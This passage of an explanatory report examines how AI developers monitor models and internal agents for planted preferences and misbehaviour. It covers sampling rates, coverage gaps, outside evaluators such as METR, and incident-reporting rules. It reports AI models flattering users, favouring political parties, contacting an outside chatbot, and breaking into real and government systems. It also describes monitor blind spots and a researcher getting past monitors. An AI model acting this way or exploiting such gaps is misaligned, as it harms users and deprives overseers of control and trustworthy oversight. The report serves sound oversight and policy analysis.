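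Another fault at Anthropic resembled the surveillance failures at trading desks. The company's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the filters had blocked 0.05% of those chats, the rate in Anthropic's later trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, they would have blocked about 66,000. A separate count of blocks in the contractors' chats would have exposed the fault, because the total would have been zero.

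In another case from 2026, researchers made models choose between candidates in the US midterm elections. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT recommended the Democrat in 97%. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's report of the study. OpenAI replied that the test, which used its API, did not reflect how ChatGPT behaves. A forced choice can turn a slight leaning into a near-unanimous result, and it does not show whether anybody intended the leaning.

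The table shows how the cases of unwanted model behaviour came to light.

| Case | How it came to light | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Grok ignores criticism of Musk and Trump | Users | Unclear |
| GPT-4o flatters users | User feedback and OpenAI's monitoring | About three days after the rollout began |
| Grok brings up "white genocide" | Users | Same day |
| Grok 4 consults Musk's views | Users | About two days |
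| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | Automated monitor | 15 minutes |
| Claude models break into real systems | Anthropic's searches of old transcripts | About seven months for the January incident |
| Grok and GPT choose different parties | Outside researchers | Unclear |

Users found three of the seven cases and helped reveal a fourth. Automated monitoring detected one while it was happening. People outside the company found all four cases in which a model's answers favoured particular people or political causes.

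This count probably understates what monitoring achieves, because when only a company's own monitor detects a problem, the company can fix it without telling anyone. The count also includes only preferences obvious enough for somebody to find.

### Watching ordinary use

Developers can study how people use a model without having staff read private conversations. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model describes each group. Analysts see each group's description and size.

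Clio could help with dividing conversations by meaning, one of the hardest parts of finding a planted preference. Suppose the shopping assistant's developer ran a similar system on a tenth of its conversations each day. The daily sample would include about 100 conversations with hospital buyers, and ten of those would recommend the favoured brand, compared with an expected two. Without manipulation, the chance of seeing ten or more is about 3 in 100,000. If the developer searched 100,000 groups of this size, about three would look this suspicious by chance, so it would need several days of data to be sure.

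The developer would also have to record which brand each answer recommended, since a summary of the user's request would not show any favouritism. To protect users' privacy, Clio drops groups that contain too few people, but this could remove the only group in which a rare preference shows.

Anthropic has also studied the values that Claude expresses. Its 2025 paper, *Values in the Wild*, started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. The researchers kept about 308,000 that called for some judgement and used a model to label the values in Claude's answers. They found 3,307 values and sorted them into five categories. The largest, at about a third, was practical values such as professionalism and clarity. In rare cases, Claude expressed values like dominance and amorality, probably because users had tricked it into ignoring its rules.

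A study like this provides a baseline, so a later version of the model that began to express loyalty to a politician might stand out. Commercial favouritism would be much less likely to show up, because an assistant can sound equally professional whichever brand of gloves it recommends.

### Monitoring the companies' own agents

Developers have published more figures on how they monitor agents that work inside their own companies. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes the sampling rates that Anthropic gave for the period up to 15 July 2026. The table adds the chance that a monitor sampling steps independently would read at least one of ten harmful steps.

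| Internal traffic | Share read by a monitor | Chance of reading at least one of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | 100% | 100% |
| Prompts and output of common coding agents, where an action could have a large effect | 25% | 94% |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 40% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 2% |
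| Additional sample of all traffic, taken inconsistently | 0.02% | 0.2% |

These arrangements exclude some users and kinds of work, so even the 100% figure does not mean complete coverage. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that monitoring now covered most other internal use of advanced agents.

After a monitor flags something, a second stage filters out common false alarms and summarises what remains. Each week, researchers then read about 50 records of agents' work. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut false positives about 185-fold, but in two cases it also removed most of the true positives.

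The shopping assistant shows why a developer might accept such a loss. Its judge produced 64 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones a day. If a second stage removed half of the true alerts and cut the false ones 185-fold, 32 true alerts and about 540 false ones would remain each day, so one in 18 would be true. A team that read 50 randomly chosen alerts a week would see about three true ones. That could be enough to expose the preference, but only if reviewers could recognise it from a single conversation.

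Anthropic's monitors look for deception, sabotage, weakened security, attempts to avoid monitoring and serious violations of what the user wanted. They also look for anything that could contribute to eight specific routes to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models. Favouring a company or a politician is not on the list, though a blatant case might count as deception. The monitors skip steps in which the agent uses no tools. Mowshowitz objects that a model could plan or try to persuade somebody in those steps, and he recommends reading at least a small random share of everything.

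OpenAI's coverage figures depend heavily on how coverage is defined. In March 2026 the company said that less than 0.1% of its coding agents' traffic was outside its monitor's coverage, according to Bot Mutiny. That summer, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system. They had access to OpenAI's code, the monitor's prompts and about a dozen staff (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

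An estimated 99.2% of traffic from internal agents using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was eligible for monitoring, meaning that OpenAI intended the monitor to read it. For a wider group of internal agents, the estimate was 75% to 94%. Because of a technical gap, the monitor probably missed about 10% of eligible Codex traffic between May and July. If both Codex estimates are right, the monitor read about 89% of all internal Codex traffic in that period.

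OpenAI's staff had found this gap before the outsiders arrived, and they fixed it during the exercise. The outsiders also found that the monitor returned errors on less than 0.2% of requests, so most of the missing traffic had never reached it. The 10% figure is uncertain because OpenAI had not logged the data needed to measure it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its models. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic said its evidence probably still supported the earlier rating, but it chose the higher one because of recent cybersecurity incidents and its own uncertainty.

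Part of Anthropic's case is that a misaligned model would have to plan harmful actions often, so monitors would probably catch it at least once before it succeeded. If a monitor had an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt, it would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts. But the chances would not be independent if the model had learned what the monitor misses. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware AI could predict some of the gaps in monitoring.

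In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

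The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They relied only on the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

In March 2026, METR noted minor misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's own assessment had missed (METR, 2026). A METR researcher working inside Anthropic later got past the company's monitors with modest effort, although METR thinks this would be very hard for current models.

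That reassurance does not apply to a person who plants a preference in a model. An employee who knows how the monitors work could exploit gaps that a model might not find. An attacker inside the company also does not need a model capable of elaborate deception; the February change to Grok took a single instruction.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes misalignment that emerges by itself from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose. It judges the risk from engineered misalignment to be low and limits the rest of its analysis to the emergent kind. Mowshowitz also guesses that the engineered risk is low, but does not find this obvious. He points out that somebody could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much worse effects than they intended.

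### From an alert to a decision

The published cases show several ways to act on a confirmed problem. A developer can stop one agent, as OpenAI did within three hours, edit a system prompt overnight, or restore an earlier model in about a day. Editing the prompt may only hide a preference that somebody trained into the weights, and restoring an earlier model works only if that version doesn't have the same problem.

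At Anthropic, researchers who read the flagged records decide which ones to escalate. In its account of GPT-4o, OpenAI describes the rollback as a company decision and does not name a person or team with the authority to order it. That omission matters little when everyone agrees that a model is faulty, but if an alert leads reviewers to suspect that a senior colleague tampered with the model, they need to know who can act without that colleague's approval.

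xAI investigated the May change to Grok itself and did not name the person responsible. An internal investigation may work well against a junior employee, since managers can examine access records and compare versions of the code. It works badly against the managers themselves.

Anthropic plans to collect records of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. The search would also look for training data that conflicts with the company's published principles for Claude. This plan addresses planted preferences more directly than the monitoring of agents does. It would help most if someone outside the development teams kept a copy of the records that insiders could not alter. Anthropic already has Claude Opus 4.8 review proposed changes to its code. Mowshowitz infers that people no longer do most of this review work. If so,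 a reviewing model with a planted preference could approve changes that a person would have questioned.

Outsiders can help only if somebody tells them what happened. According to Bot Mutiny, an OpenAI model got into four Australian government systems in June 2026, and the company sent notice nearly three months later by email to a public inbox. By contrast, the fast response to the agent that contacted a chatbot did not require telling anybody outside the company.

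### Duties to report incidents

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines for the companies that sign it. California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

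| Rules | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
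| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |

These duties would miss many planted preferences. SB 53 covers unauthorised changes to a model's weights only if they lead to death or injury. If somebody injured another person after following violent advice from a model like the one Lamerton and Roger trained, the developer might have to report it. SB 53 would not cover the shopping assistant's favouritism. It might also not cover a preference that the chief executive had ordered, because the company could argue that he had authorised the change.

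The EU's definition is broader because it includes violations of fundamental rights. It might cover a model that treated users differently because of their politics. But the developer would still have to link the model to a serious harm, whereas a bank must send a STOR as soon as it reasonably suspects market abuse.

SB 53 provides for cases in which senior people are the suspects. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. Officers and directors receive these reports at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director whom a report accuses. But the protected employees are those responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, which might not include an engineer who prepares training data.

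*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, that Anthropic's compliance framework places no binding limits on models used only inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility. According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews reported on 14 October 2026 that the EU AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

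### Outside evaluators and auditors

METR has gained more access to AI companies over the past year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company let outside evaluators work alongside its staff, check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

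Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff were receiving almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment team. The company cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), but it can still withhold evidence. METR stated its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors.

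Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the companies it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, so Amodei's comparison with bank supervision is weakest when the evidence points to the company's own leaders, which is when independence matters most.

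The White House has also asked companies to bring in auditors. On 3 December 2026, according to Reuters, it said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI division now makes Grok. The agreement implements voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.
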